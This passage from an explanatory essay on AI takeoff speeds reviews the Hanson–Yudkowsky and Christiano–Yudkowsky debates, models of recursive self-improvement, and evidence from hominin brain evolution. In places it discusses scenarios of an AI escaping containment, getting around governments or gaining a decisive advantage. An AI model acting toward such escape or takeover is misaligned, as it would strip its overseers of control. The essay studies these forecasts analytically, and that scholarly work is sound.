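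Yudkowsky was astonished that Hanson would treat a computer mouse as comparable to a bigger prefrontal cortex. He expected an intelligence explosion to come mainly from AIs rewriting the equivalent of their brains, and to a lesser extent from better hardware. People can pick up and use a mouse, but they can't install "an improved cortical algorithm" or faster neurons in their heads without technology so advanced that an AI could build a much better brain from scratch with the same resources.

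Hanson replied that this was the point he had been waiting for Yudkowsky to argue. He asked why, in a society with several AIs, one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to the others, and why an AI would use them for war when it could trade.

I think Yudkowsky and Hanson are right about different things. Yudkowsky gives a good reason to think people would fall behind AIs, since a person can't run an AI's improved software. But another AI might be able to run it as soon as its owners got hold of the code, so he hasn't shown that one AI would leave all the others behind. The leaks Hanson describes could keep any single AI from taking over without helping humans follow what the AIs are doing.

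Leaks also need to be fast enough to keep a leader from getting far ahead. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, pointed out that companies often keep technical secrets for months and armies for much longer. Hanson answered that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees, not that secrets are never kept. He expected the race to build the first emulation of a human brain to be close, with the leader perhaps no more than a year ahead.

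In *Outside View of Singularity*, a post from June 2008, Hanson argued that the first groups to adopt each new way of life had gained a smaller advantage each time. Britain started the industrial revolution, for example, but didn't gain much on the rest of Western Europe. He gave three possible reasons. One is that people have become better at sharing information, and another is that they depend on one another over larger areas, so a small group finds it harder to push the rest aside. The third is that if a head start lasts for a fixed fraction of the time the economy takes to double, it covers fewer generations when the economy doubles faster.

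How much a leader gains depends on whether head starts shrink along with the doubling time. Suppose output doubles every month. If head starts shrink too, rivals catch up within a few weeks and the leader gains little. But if rivals still need six months to copy an innovation, because lawyers, spies and engineers work no faster than before, the leader's output has time to double six times, growing 64-fold. A commenter on Hanson's post added that software is easier to hide than a plough or a steam engine, since a company can keep the code on its own server and let customers see only what it does.

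### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson thought the world economy might really reach a doubling time of weeks to a month, and his argument for this doesn't involve an AI redesigning itself.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson divides human history into eras of fairly steady growth in output, with short transitions between them. During the roughly two million years of foraging, the population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million, which is between eight and nine doublings, or one every quarter of a million years. Farmers then doubled their numbers about every 900 years. After the industrial revolution, world output came to double about every 15 years.

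| Era | Doubling time | Compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times faster |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times faster |
| The next era, if the pattern holds | a week to a month | 60 to 250 times faster |

The change to farming took a few thousand years and the change to industry a few centuries, in both cases much less time than the old economy needed to double. Hanson also counted nine doublings in the foraging era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era. If eras last for similar numbers of doublings, the next transition is already overdue. Animal brains doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared, and if the industrial era also lasts for about 16 doublings, the next era should begin around 2075.

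The last row of the table doesn't quite follow from the others. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. A week to a month fits better with an earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998). It fitted several exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years, using a formula that lets one era blend slowly into the next. In this model the world is still moving from farming to industry, and the industrial economy by itself doubles every 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Each of the last three modes was between about 147 and 239 times faster than the one before. Dividing 329 weeks by factors in that range gives Hanson's estimates of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks for the next doubling time, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

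Hanson's estimate of the next era's doubling time is less precise than it looks. Hanson also tried adding four exponential curves together, and this fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. But it gave possible doubling times for the next era ranging from about two and a half weeks to four years. With the shortest doubling time, a country's output would grow more than a millionfold in a year, while with the longest it would grow by about a fifth, which is fast but well within what people could follow. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the history "weakly suggests" an era of very fast doublings.

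Some writers doubt that there were separate eras. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short note on the history of economic output, lists the successive doubling times since the year 0 as 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. On these figures, growth sped up more or less continuously until 1975, with no clear break at the industrial revolution. *Phase transitions and AGI* accepts that farming was a distinct break but finds the change to industry less clear, partly because Europeans were already getting richer in the centuries before it.

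Hanson had tested a hyperbola, which accelerates smoothly, but it fit much worse, with an average error of 10%, and predicted infinite output in 2004. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a forum post about these theories, complains that people in this field, Hanson included, rarely measure systematically how well their curves fit. Hanson's data are also thin, with only two population estimates for the whole foraging era before 10,000 BC. The doubling times listed in *Hyperbolic growth* have been getting longer since 1975, whereas his preferred model has growth still speeding up over that period, towards a doubling every 6.3 years.

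### Trends or causes

Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that Hanson was extending a trend past the point where its cause would change. His example, as in 1996, was the steady improvement of computer chips, whose pace human engineers had set. He expected progress to speed up if minds a million times faster took over, and wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if it didn't. He did not predict how much faster it would go.

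To explain why he expected a sharp change, Yudkowsky compared progress so far to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at a steady speed. If the wheelbarrow's speed were instead proportional to the distance already covered, that distance would grow exponentially, as intelligence does in Bostrom's formula if recalcitrance stays constant. Evolution improved brains without brains redesigning evolution, and scientists improved their knowledge without redesigning their brains. An AI that redesigned itself could use each improvement to help make the next. Yudkowsky thought this would lead to either almost no growth or an explosion, with only a narrow range in between that would allow a smooth, slow takeoff.

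Hanson tried to check this against history. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, then the biggest speed-ups should have come from things like sex, which changed how evolution works, and writing, which changed how people think. He didn't find that pattern. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers. He asked why we should expect such a change to cause the next speed-up if such changes hadn't caused the earlier ones.

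Yudkowsky answered that output is the wrong thing to measure. If a new kind of wolf is 20% better at hunting but burns 10% more energy, it replaces the old kind, and the land can then support fewer wolves. The design has improved even though the population has fallen. He applied the same reasoning to farming. It let about a hundred times as many people live, but he doubted that they had a hundred times as many useful ideas. He was more interested in how settled farmers traded regularly and kept records of their debts, which led to writing.

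The wolf example does show that measuring output can miss an important change. It also makes the theory hard to test. Hanson raised this problem, saying that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he hoped there was some other data behind them. Yudkowsky replied that he needed less data because he was making only rough predictions. That reply works for his claim that faster minds would speed up progress, but less well for his claim that a smooth takeoff is unlikely, which depends on how wide the range is between no growth and an explosion.

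Hanson relied on his own pattern less than Yudkowsky sometimes implied. When asked how surprised he would be if it failed, he put the chance of failure at between a quarter and a half.

### Fast change across a whole economy

Hanson expected extraordinarily fast change, though he didn't expect an AI in somebody's basement to take over the world. He estimated that if the next transition is as gradual as the industrial revolution was, allowing for the faster pace, the world economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. Two years after that, it might have grown a millionfold. In *Flexible Law Wins*, another post on his growth modes, he again estimates that the world economy would take about five years to go from doubling every 15 years to doubling every few weeks or less.

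He expected growth to be spread out because an economy has so many interdependent parts that even an enormous improvement in one improves the whole only a little. Even radical nanotechnology, he argued, would only make manufacturing equipment cheap, which accounted for less than a tenth of American output. Human labour is different because almost everything needs it. He guessed that engineers would scan human brains in enough detail to run copies of them on computers. These copies would be no cleverer than the people they came from, but a company could make a new worker far more quickly than parents can raise and educate one. Computers would also keep getting cheaper, and a bigger economy would spend more on improving them.

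Hanson thought that machines merely as capable as people would be enough for very fast growth. By the definition used here, that growth needn't involve an intelligence explosion. If he was right, limits on machine intelligence wouldn't necessarily keep change at a human pace.

He and Yudkowsky debated the subject again, live, in 2011. According to *Tracing the steps*, a reader's essay about the debate, Hanson asked whether a small group would end up controlling all the resources or the whole civilisation would take part in the change, and Yudkowsky defended his scenario of "a brain in a box in a basement". A commenter on the essay thought this scenario had been optimistic in one respect, because Yudkowsky was asking what could go wrong even if people tried to keep a dangerous AI locked up, and the years since had shown that they probably wouldn't try.

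People would be more likely to notice the change Hanson described. A machine in a basement might go through many improvements before anyone outside knew, whereas millions of people would see their wages, investments and shop prices change. Keeping up would be harder. If the economy doubled every month, it would be about 500 times larger after nine months. Hanson expected organisations to hand their important decisions to fast machine minds, which he wrote would "marginalize slow bureaucratic human committees, regulators, and the like".

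## What human evolution shows about speed and about returns to intelligence

Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue could show only that a small change in brains once had an enormous effect. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) used the same history to argue about returns on cognitive reinvestment. He asked whether each improvement to the brains of human ancestors took longer than the last. If it didn't, he reasoned, an AI that works on its own design should also be able to keep improving.

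### The multiplier k

He gave a simple version of the argument in 2016, in an interview with the science writer Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Suppose an AI improves itself by some amount, and this makes it clever enough to find further improvements k times as large. As with the neutrons in Fermi's pile, everything then depends on whether k is above or below 1. If the first gain is worth 10 points on some scale of ability, five rounds go like this:

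| Round | Gain if k = 0.8 | Total | Gain if k = 1.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 12 | 22 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 24.4 | 14.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 29.5 | 17.3 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 33.6 | 20.7 | 74.4 |

The total never passes 50 when k is 0.8, however long the process runs. But when k is 1.2, it passes 1,800 by the twentieth round, and that round alone adds more than 300 points.

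But k may change, and Yudkowsky's condition for an explosion was that k stays above 1 for long enough. If each gain is 1.2 times the previous one through the tenth round and 0.8 times the previous one after that, the total levels off at about 466 points. The figures for the first ten rounds would be the same as in a real explosion.

As with the pile, the multiplier alone doesn't determine how fast self-improvement goes. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last months or years, or days or seconds. He was also very uncertain about what signs of competence the AI would show in the meantime.

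The 2013 paper describes three positions on k. The first is that k is below 1 and self-improvement fizzles out, because many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. On this view, w units of work produce only log(w) units of improvement. Using natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work produce an improvement of 6.908. If the AI adds that improvement to its work, the figure rises to 6.915, and another round changes it by less than 0.00001.

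Yudkowsky took Hanson's view to be roughly that k is slightly above 1, which would give people some chance to react. Yudkowsky expected k to be well above 1 and the rounds to be short.

### What Yudkowsky infers from growing brains

In 2013 nobody could measure k for a self-improving AI, so Yudkowsky looked for evidence in the history of the hominins, the human line since it split from the chimpanzees'. By his paper's rough dates, *Australopithecus*, which walked upright but had a roughly ape-sized brain, took 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took another 1.8 million to evolve into modern humans. If improvements had been getting ten times harder, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. Yudkowsky accepted that the two steps might not be the same size, but replied that progress seems to have been steady or speeding up a little, judging by brain sizes,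 preserved tools and campfires.

His second argument comes from population genetics. Suppose a mutation gives its bearers on average a fraction s more offspring than others in a population of N. Then:

- its chance of eventually spreading to everyone is about 2s
- if it does spread, this takes about 2 ln(N) / s generations

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations, or roughly 22,000 years, to do so. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 219,000 years. With a 0.03% advantage, the time rises to 2.2 million years. If each improvement to the brain had been worth only a tenth as much as the one before, evolution would soon have stopped.

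That limits how quickly the benefit to survival and reproduction can have fallen, but this benefit isn't quite the same as the gain in thinking ability. If hominins competed for mates by being witty, someone only slightly cleverer than the rest might have had many more children. Yudkowsky granted that such sexual selection would weaken the argument, since an AI doesn't get a similarly large reward for being slightly better at a scientific problem.

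Yudkowsky also pointed out that the brain uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with less energy. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, and the saved energy would go to other uses. Hominin brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy it required. He acknowledged that we can infer very little from this about how large the returns were.

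To get from brains to AI, he imagined what would happen if the thing being improved also did the improving. A formula makes the idea more exact. Let I be intelligence and P the total selection that has gone into it so far, and suppose that I = P^b. Natural selection adds to P from outside. In a self-improving AI, P instead rises at a rate proportional to I, and the outcome depends on b:

- If b is 1/2, intelligence climbs in a straight line.
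- If b is between 1/2 and 1, it speeds up, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If b is 1, it grows exponentially.
- If b is above 1, it heads for infinity at a finite date, as it can in Bostrom's formula when recalcitrance falls.

Yudkowsky thought b was about 1 or somewhat higher for hominins, which would make an AI's growth at least exponential. Later models of software research use a quantity called r in the same way.

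However, what was difficult for evolution may not be difficult for engineers. Yudkowsky argued that intelligent designers should have an easier time at every stage because they can plan. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, since it can't plan ahead and few intermediate designs would be useful. But Yudkowsky also noted that engineers might find the early stages vastly easier than evolution did and the later ones only slightly easier, in which case their progress would slow down even though evolution's hadn't.

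Yudkowsky also listed a selection effect among the things to correct for. Nobody exists to study the fossils on planets where intelligence didn't evolve, so people would find that it had evolved on their own planet even if that had required extraordinary luck.

### Three million years of skulls

*Australopithecus* had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres, compared with 1,350 to 1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Most of the growth came within about the last two million years. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (2023), which compares 193 fossils, finds that brain volume increased very slowly before then and was still around 500 cubic centimetres at that point.

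Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies into a single series of 233 skulls covering 3.19 million years. A single line fitted to the whole series shows brain volume doubling about every 1.7 million years. When he grouped the skulls into periods of 100,000 years, he found that brain size changed little until 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, changed little again until 0.7 million, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. It has fallen slightly since.

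This pattern depends partly on the length of the periods used to group the data. With periods of 50,000 years, Gingerich couldn't tell the two phases of growth from random drift. With periods of 200,000 years, growth was clear but the quiet phases looked random.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found instead that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. Their analysis allowed for body size and for how closely the species were related, and they repeated it with 1,000 versions of the fossil data and 1,000 possible family trees. They argue that the results contradict the idea that br
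ains grew in short bursts separated by long periods of stability. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023), by contrast, argues that growth was too uneven to come from gradual processes within species.

None of these studies finds the steady slowdown expected under constant selection if improvements had kept getting harder, which gives Yudkowsky some support. But brain size stood still during Gingerich's two quiet phases, which cover two million of the 3.2 million years. That shouldn't have happened if steady selection for intelligence had kept producing similar gains. Either the selection pressure varied a good deal, or brains improved without growing.

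Food may explain some of the timing. A review by Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, describes the theory that *Homo erectus* ate richer food than its ancestors and so could manage with a smaller gut, which left more energy for the brain. Better tools and hunting would have improved the diet, which would have supported a larger brain, which would in turn have helped with tools and hunting. Püschel and colleagues likewise think their results fit a feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language.

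If so, the hominin record already includes some of the feedback that Yudkowsky wanted to add for AI, which makes b much harder to estimate. Suppose intelligence rose at a constant rate while total selection, helped by culture, rose with the square of time. Then b was only 1/2, and an AI with the same returns would also improve at a constant rate instead of exploding.

Yudkowsky considered that selection for intelligence might have increased. He thought this would explain why brains seemed to grow faster over time, but that returns still could not have diminished strongly, because a mutation had to provide enough benefit to spread. This is a good argument against the claim that returns collapsed, but a weaker one against the claim that b was somewhat below 1, which would be enough to prevent exponential growth.

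### An ordinary primate brain with more neurons

Yudkowsky thought human and chimpanzee brains almost certainly differ mostly in their algorithms. He argued that evolution can change an organ's size quickly, so if a chimpanzee-like brain had only needed to be four times larger, humans would probably have appeared much sooner.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel studied brains by counting their cells. Her results, as summarised in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, suggest that the human brain is an enlarged version of a typical primate brain in its number of neurons. Its mass is what one would predict for a primate with that many neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a later study of the same kind, concludes that the human brain is "not extraordinary within primates" apart from its total number of neurons. People have about 86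 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*.

Intelligence doesn't depend only on the total number of neurons, though. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times as many as in a human brain. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex, the outer layer where much of thinking takes place, had only 5.6 billion. Small brains can also do more than their size suggests. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres.

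These counts don't measure how the neurons connect or what they compute, so Yudkowsky could still be right about algorithms. But they make it less likely that evolution had to invent a new kind of brain. A shortage of energy may have caused some of the delay, since *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors overcame a limit on food that still restricts other primates.

If an ordinary brain design with three times the neurons was enough to produce people, then AI developers might make a lot of progress by adding computing power. Yudkowsky thought it possible that an AI could go from k below 1 to k above 1 because somebody ran it on far more hardware, though he saw no way to estimate the chance. But a threefold difference in neurons is small compared with the difference between what people and chimpanzees have achieved, so something besides the individual brain may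 account for much of that difference.

### Long gaps between better brains and better tools

The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi in Kenya and date from about 3.3 million years ago. According to Key, sharp flakes of the Oldowan type appear by about 2.9 million years ago and handaxes by about 1.75 million. People kept making handaxes until between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago, a span of about 1.5 million years, or some 60,000 generations.

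In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap between African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost their craft, so repeated forgetting does not explain why stone tools changed so little. Early humans also made bone tools, used fire and built wooden structures during the same period, and because wood rots, there may have been more progress than the surviving evidence shows.

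Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for the point at which people started to rely on improvements made by earlier generations. They counted the steps needed to make each type of tool. Counting inventions wouldn't have shown when this reliance began, because a longer list of inventions needn't contain more complicated ones, a problem that *Complexity and technological evolution* (2017) finds in older studies of culture. Paige and Perreault compared the ancient tools with ones made by other primates, by people with no experience of stoneworking and by random flaking. They found that the ancient tools became significantly more complex than these only after about 600,000 years ago.

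The step counts below come from ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), and the brain phases come from Gingerich.

| Years ago | Steps to make a tool | What brain size was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 1 to 6 | little change until 2.0 million, then growth |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4 to 7 | growth until 1.5 million, then little change until 700,000 |
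| After 600,000 | 5 to 18 | growth until about 10,000 years ago |

Brains had already grown a lot by 1.5 million years ago, but for the next 900,000 years stone tools stayed close to what a beginner could make. Larger brains may have helped in other ways, such as better hunting or a more complicated social life. The large technological returns came much later, at about the time people began to build on each other's work.

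Our own species has a similar delay in its history. Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, which Jean-Jacques Hublin and his colleagues described in 2017, are about 300,000 years old. The skulls have nearly modern faces and held brains about as large as ours, although the braincase is longer and lower. People like these and their descendants foraged for nearly all the time since.

Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in 2000 that behaviours such as making art, ornaments and specialised tools appeared gradually in Africa, in different places and often tens of thousands of years before the supposed "human revolution" of about 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. Some archaeologists had thought that these behaviours arrived together suddenly in that revolution, perhaps because of a change in the brain. McBrearty and Brooks argued that this impression came from paying too much attention to Europe.

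*The acheulean handaxe* (2016) describes signs of modern behaviour at several African sites 90,000 to 70,000 years ago. These signs vanished between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and returned later at different times. A permanent upgrade to the brain doesn't explain this well. A group can lose knowledge when it shrinks or loses touch with its neighbours, even if its members' brains stay the same. The paper also questions both of the usual explanations for why change sped up after handaxes, and suggests that making handaxes may have been partly instinctive, like birdsong. If that is right, the handaxe's long history is weaker evidence of how slowly early culture changed.

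### Whether culture did most of the work

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the biologist Peter Richerson explain human success mainly by culture. On their account, people do well because they copy skills that no one person could have invented, and each generation adds a little. Henrich's examples include European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. The explorers were presumably as clever as anyone else, but they hadn't learned how to find and prepare the local food. Population size matters too, because a larger, better-connected population has more people who might find an improvement and more who can learn it.

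Teaching and language probably improved along with the tools. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) scored how learners would have picked up each of 103 Stone Age practices. They concluded that people could explain things openly to each other by at least 600,000 years ago, perhaps with both gestures and words, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, and they changed about 12% of them after consulting other specialists. But the date of 600,000 years ago is close to the one that Paige and Perreault reached by counting steps.

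Yudkowsky considered this explanation in 2013 and saw how it could undermine his case. Humans outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better, and the more of the difference between the species this explains, the less is due to better brains. A species might also be able to learn to accumulate knowledge only once. An AI that has learned from human writing already has access to the knowledge humans have accumulated, so making it cleverer wouldn't repeat the jump from chimpanzees to humans. In that case, k could be modest even though human history looks explosive.

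One reply is that culture needs a certain kind of brain. Yudkowsky wrote that even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that more or less the same genes produced the brains that chipped handaxes and the brains that later invented nuclear reactors. The supplement uses this to argue that intelligence follows general principles. The observation also fits the cultural explanation, because if the genes were much the same, they can't be the main reason only the later group had reactors.

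Yudkowsky's other reply was that AIs can share knowledge far better than people can. Raising and training a scientist takes about 25 years. If an engineer can copy a trained AI onto another computer in an hour, that is about 220,000 times faster, and the copy knows everything the original knew. He suggested that humanity might be only 1% of the way past the threshold of communication, with most of the benefits still to come.

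He then argued against this by supposing that what a population achieves depends on its size multiplied by the share of knowledge its members pass on. A thousand people who pass on 1% then score 10, which beats a hundred million who pass on nothing. But a thousand who pass on everything score only 1,000, while a hundred million who pass on 1% score a million. So starting to share a little knowledge can matter more than going from there to sharing all of it. This argument is weaker against a large group of AIs than a small one, and people can run more copies of an AI wherever they have the computers.

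Yudkowsky also asked why the printing press seemed to bring larger gains than speech or writing had, if the important threshold lay so far in the past. The question is reasonable, but about three centuries passed between Gutenberg's press and the industrial revolution, and much else changed in that time.

The number of copies of an AI may not be a good guide to how much they achieve. A large human population has an advantage partly because its members know different things and try different approaches. A million copies of one AI would start with the same knowledge and might make the same mistakes. They would have to work on different problems and test their answers, with the delays that Kelly described, before they had anything new to share.

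If culture and population explain most of the human advantage, an AI could still outpace people, but the change might be easier to see coming. A cleverly redesigned AI might run on a single server, whereas a very large population of AIs needs data centres, which outsiders can count. Following what the AIs were learning would be harder, because people would have to read and understand discoveries about as fast as the AIs could share them.

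### What someone living through it would have noticed

The skulls make it possible to work out how little changed within any one lifetime. Brain volume rose by about 900 cubic centimetres in three million years, which is 120,000 generations of 25 years:

900 / 120,000 = 0.0075 cubic centimetres per generation

That is the volume of a cube less than two millimetres across. Even if all the growth happened in Gingerich's two active phases, it would come to only about a fiftieth of a cubic centimetre per generation.

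Ordinary differences between people would have hidden the growth in brain size. In one sample of 906 modern brains that Gingerich uses, the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals typically differ from the average, is about 124 cubic centimetres. Suppose early humans had measured the brain volumes of 100 people, and their descendants had compared the results with 100 of their own. With that much variation, the average would have had to rise by about 35 cubic centimetres before the descendants could be fairly confident that it had changed. At the average rate of growth, that would have taken about 4,700 generations, or nearly 120,000 years.

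If an AI takeoff were too fast for people to follow, they would have the opposite problem from early humans, who would have had to live far longer to notice humanity emerging. People also have better ways of noticing progress in AI, because they can give an old system and a new one the same test on the same day.

It may seem possible to convert evolution's timescale into one for AI. Life is about 3.8 billion years old and our species about 300,000 years old, so humans have existed for about one part in 12,700 of the history of life. The same fraction of 70 years of AI research is about two days. But this answer depends heavily on the choice of dates:

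| The whole period | The final stage | Final stage, scaled to 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| Life, 3.8 billion years | Farming, 10,000 years | about an hour and a half |
| Life, 3.8 billion years | *Homo sapiens*, 300,000 years | 2 days |
| Life, 3.8 billion years | Brain growth, 3 million years | 20 days |
| Animal brains, 600 million years | *Homo sapiens*, 300,000 years | 13 days |
| Animal brains, 600 million years | Hominins, 7 million years | 10 months |

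A government could pass an emergency law in ten months but could barely arrange a meeting in an hour and a half. All five choices of dates are defensible, and there is no reason to expect the stages of AI research to take up the same proportions of time as those in the history of life. The two-day figure therefore can't be used to predict how long a takeoff would last.

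## The case for a gradual takeoff, from 2018, and a bet that tested it

In "Takeoff Speeds", an essay from February 2018, Paul Christiano argued that he expected weaker AI systems to transform the world before anyone built a very powerful one. On the opposing view, AI may repeat the human pattern, and the systems just short of the threshold may change the world no more than chimpanzees did. Both sides thought that superintelligence would change everything, so he thought they disagreed mainly about the years before it. He expected people to build superintelligence in a world already in upheaval, while the other side expected a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain an overwhelming advantage.

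### What Christiano means by slow

AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI progress, points out that it is often unclear what would count as a takeoff. Christiano therefore based his definition on world output, which statisticians already measure. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

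| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3%, close to the recent rate |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

So even in the slow version, the world economy grows about six times as fast as it does now, and then faster still. If each doubling took half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 series, all the doublings after the four-year one would take four years in total. Anyone who waited for the four-year doubling to finish before accepting that a takeoff had begun would have only those four years left.

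Christiano's condition is easier to meet than it may look, because it allows the doubling time to fall by a factor of four from one doubling to the next. The doubling times since the year 0 listed in *Hyperbolic growth* never fell by more than a factor of three. A takeoff would be fast in his sense only if growth sped up more abruptly than it has at any time in those two thousand years.

Bostrom instead measured the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, notes that the two definitions can classify the same takeoff differently when AI improves rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys it. If weaker systems doubled world output in four years, and a laboratory then went from human-level AI to superintelligence in two days, Christiano would call the takeoff slow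 and Bostrom would call it fast. The review also warns against confusing a gradual takeoff with a distant one, since AI could reach human level soon and still improve gradually afterwards.

### Why weaker versions should come first

Christiano's main argument has two premises. The first is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so somebody will usually build it first. The second is that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. He thought this reasoning had a great record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

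Humans and chimpanzees look like another exception, and Christiano considered them the best argument for a fast takeoff. He answered that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to produce technology, and that the ability of human groups to outcompete everyone else was close to a side effect. If evolution had selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, they might have been much better at it.

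A dog breeder who chooses puppies for herding will see the skill improve litter by litter, while one who chooses them for their coats may suddenly get a litter that herds sheep brilliantly. AI developers resemble the first breeder, because they test each system for usefulness and keep what helps. Christiano concluded that an AI at the chimpanzee stage would look nothing like a chimpanzee. He thought such an AI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018.

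*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a forum post that critically examines this argument, calls it the "argument from changing selection pressures" and complains that such an influential idea had received very little engagement. It also points out that Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than anything in mainstream forecasts.

The argument explains how evolution could have produced a jump that developers would avoid, but developers can select only among designs they know how to build. If a general system requires an idea that nobody has had yet, they will make narrow systems as useful as possible and may still see a jump when somebody finds the idea. Christiano doubted that there was such an idea, because AI had so far depended relatively little on single insights.

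### Yudkowsky's replies in 2021

Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano directly. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes the exchange and presents it as a sequel to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson.

Yudkowsky first objected to Christiano's description of the opposing view, in which growth accelerates from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky said he mainly expected growth to stay at 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thought output would never grow by 3,000%, because nobody would be alive to buy anything.

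He expected growth to stay ordinary beforehand because of bureaucracy. People could already design a vaccine in about a day, he said, and spent the rest of the time getting permission to sell it. If approval takes a year, an AI that cuts the design time from a day to an hour shortens the whole process by about a quarter of one percent. He thought the same of housing, where the law often forbids construction that would make people richer. He thought AI wouldn't affect the growth figures much until it was clever enough to get around governments.

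This resembles Kelly's point that thinking is only part of the work, but Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In his view, delays in the outside world hold back AI's visible effects while its abilities keep rising, so the effects may all come at once.

Christiano thought this was too pessimistic about the economy. People also build factories, solar panels, robots, power lines and computers, and he doubted that every country would refuse to let AI improve them.

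Yudkowsky also rejected the premise that a slightly worse AI would have nearly the same effect. He argued that no company had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its value, and that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had most of its design and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers did not first build aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. The precursors that people can always find in hindsight may have had no noticeable effect.

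On the chimpanzee comparison, Yudkowsky agreed that developers' selection for usefulness should change the path. But he thought AI developers could still come across a small change that produces a much more general mind, as evolution had. He said Christiano had shown that AI might develop differently, not that it would. That is a fair complaint, but it applies to Yudkowsky too, since the human case doesn't show that AI will develop the same way.

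### How a smooth cause could still surprise people

Christiano's best reply was that if one system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, then years earlier there would have been a system that could do it in a month, and that earlier system would have started the explosion. More generally, he expected AI to overtake people at AI research when it was about as fast as they are, and he saw no reason this would happen only once it was vastly faster. He imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field, doubling it again six months later and again three months after that.

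Yudkowsky answered with the nuclear pile, where a tiny difference in k separates a reaction that dies out from one that keeps growing.

Which of them is right depends on how long each round of self-improvement takes. When k is 1.01, a doubling takes about 70 rounds. If a round takes a day, people have ten weeks to watch the first doubling, and slower self-improvers will probably have come before faster ones, as Christiano expected. If a round takes a minute, the first doubling takes about 70 minutes, and the earlier system with k just below 1 will have done nothing to worry anyone. Training a large AI model takes weeks or months, which favours Christiano as long as self-improvement depends on training new models, but less so if an AI can improve itself by rewriting the software around it.

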